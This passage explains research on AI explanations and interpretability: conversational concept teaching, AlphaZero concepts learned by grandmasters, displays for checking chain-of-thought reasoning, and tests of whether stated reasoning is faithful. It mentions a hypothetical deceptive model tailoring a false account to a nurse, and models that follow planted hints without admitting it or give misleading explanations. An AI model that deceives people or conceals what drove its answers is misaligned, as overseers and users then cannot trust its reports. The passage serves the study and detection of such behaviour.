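Sometimes people and a language model lack a word for a concept they need to discuss. Kim and colleagues describe a method that adds a new word for it to the model's vocabulary. The word could refer, for example, to the model's own notion of a good answer, which may differ from a person's. People can then use the word to ask the model about the concept.

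In the paper, Kim and colleagues argue for a line of research and report no experiments. They acknowledge that a conversation can miss important behaviour because it covers only what one side thinks to raise. They accept this loss of completeness in return for interaction, but suggest that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings may be better where safety is critical.

The approach also depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could give the nurse a false account, and an accurate estimate of what she knows would help it choose one she would believe. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question such a model while altering parts of its network, then compare its explanations with the effects of the changes. They liken this to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery.

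It's also hard to tell whether an agentic method works. The person's replies help determine what the model explains next, so two nurses will receive different explanations. Researchers can't easily repeat a session or change one part of it while keeping the rest the same. Kim and colleagues propose using other language models in place of people for quick, cheap tests, but the final tests still need people. Those tests could measure whether a person can get the model to behave as she wants or predict its output on new cases.

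### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Kim and colleagues hope that such conversations will eventually teach people things that only machines have learned. Their hope is based on a chess study that did not use conversation. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

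When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, v, of the same length. The position's score for that concept is v · z, the sum of each number multiplied by its weight.

AlphaZero looks ahead by comparing many possible continuations of a game and choosing one. The researchers searched for weights that scored the chosen continuation higher than a rejected one at every step. If the chosen continuation scores 2, 4 and 5 over three moves while the rejected one scores 1, 1 and 0, the weights may represent something that AlphaZero's plan builds up. The researchers also searched for weights that scored the chosen continuation lower at every step, which would represent something the plan avoids. To keep each concept simple, they favoured lists of mostly zero weights.

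This produced many concepts, including familiar ones and ones that applied to only a single position. The researchers filtered them in two steps:

1. They checked whether another program could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
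2. They checked whether the concept was new. They tried to rebuild its weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both tests. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of them. Each player solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts, so the players had to learn from examples, as people did with the prototypes in Kim's thesis.

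| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then moved the bishop to the same square. The pushed pawn weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players normally avoid that trade because a queen is worth nine points and a knight and bishop together are worth six. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

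The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error can't be below about 0.3 when eight concepts improve by at least one whole puzzle and two get worse by at least one. The gain may still be statistically significant, but it is less certain than they report.

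The study also can't show that the players learned these particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have prompted them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They had tested a similar possibility with the computer students by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved less, but the grandmasters had no such comparison group. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds.

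### Making written reasoning easier to check

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can write pages of reasons for their answers. Many write out their reasoning step by step before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A reader may struggle to find one wrong step in a long block of text.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better display helps people check a model's reasoning. They showed students solutions to school mathematics problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. If one step counted six inches as 0.6 feet, the answer would be 72 square feet instead of 50. Each student judged ten solutions and had to identify the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

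The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four displays and analysed the results of 125. One display was plain text. The other three showed the same reasoning as highlighted text, simple program code, or a diagram with arrows between the quantities. These three also had buttons for moving through the steps and a summary of the problem, and they showed each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared.

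| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. None was significantly faster in direct comparisons, and the three didn't differ significantly from one another in how accurately students judged the solutions.

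Finding the faulty step is the more convincing measure. Nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the first measure, higher than any group did. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether the displays make people reject good reasoning. The plain text had no summary or colours, so those features may have helped more than the buttons did.

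Displays can also help specialists who have to check thousands of explanations. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents a tool for reviewing a model's explanations of its answers to questions about images. One of the tool's automatic scores is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms. A low score can also result from the scoring model's mistake, so the tool lets people see how the score was produced. Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners found more potential problems when using the tool's interactive charts than when using a spreadsheet-style list, though some preferred the simpler list for examining individual cases.

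Both tools help people check whether an explanation is right about the mathematics or the image. An explanation can pass that check without describing how the model arrived at its answer.

### Does the stated reasoning match the computation?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, the same requirement as fidelity in an attribution. An explanation can be fluent without being faithful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models have little insight into why they do well on some tasks and badly on others, and compare the models to native speakers who form perfect sentences but can't teach the rules of grammar.

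One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. Suppose the nurse mentions that a senior doctor considers a patient low-risk, and the model agrees but cites only the patient's blood tests. If it gives a different answer when she leaves out the doctor's opinion, its explanation omitted something that affected its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments of this kind by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Chen, Benton and colleagues in 2025. Language models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

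Researchers also test reasoning by changing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If removing the second half of the reasoning doesn't change the answer, that half probably contributed little. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who call some reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

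However, written reasoning can shape the model's answer, because each step becomes part of the context from which the model computes the rest. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. So a long calculation that the model couldn't do without writing it down is probably better evidence of how it got the answer than a paragraph of reasons for a quick judgement.

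Models trained to reason at length may also be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only one kind of hint and one collection of questions. Another study it cites found that a model's reasoning can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

### Can an imperfect explanation still be useful?

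Hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models follow them less often. They also reveal failures without showing how much a typical explanation tells its reader. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with a version of counterfactual simulation. A language model decided, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

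(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has delivered 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, so the score is 30%.

Explanations helped with all 18 models tested, across 7,000 pairs of cases. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and plain accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. But inconsistency wasn't the main problem for one model that scored about 36%, since perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given 78%.

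Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. These were almost as useful:

| Family of models | Score with the model's own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude from the differences that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The table also shows that roughly nine tenths of the benefit was available without that knowledge. Language models may judge such cases by similar criteria, so a sensible account from one helps predict what another will do. The explanations are therefore useful, but they are only weak evidence that a model can report on its own computation.

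Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Explanations of moral choices like this one were the least informative, averaging 6%, compared with 43% for explanations of diabetes predictions.

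The predictors in this experiment were language models, but there is some evidence that people benefit too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanation, but they saw explanations in a second phase, so practice could account for part of the gain. When language models made the predictions, step-by-step reasoning written before the answer helped no more than a justification written afterwards.

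The nurse can't tell from an average gain whether to believe a particular explanation, but she can run a similar test for one patient. If the explanation is that he ranked highly because he lives alone, she can enter the same record in a new conversation, changed to say that he lives with his daughter, and see whether his rank falls. A new conversation keeps the model's first answer out of the context, where it could influence the second. The explanation helps her choose which facts to change, but she won't know to test a fact that affected the ranking if the explanation omits it.
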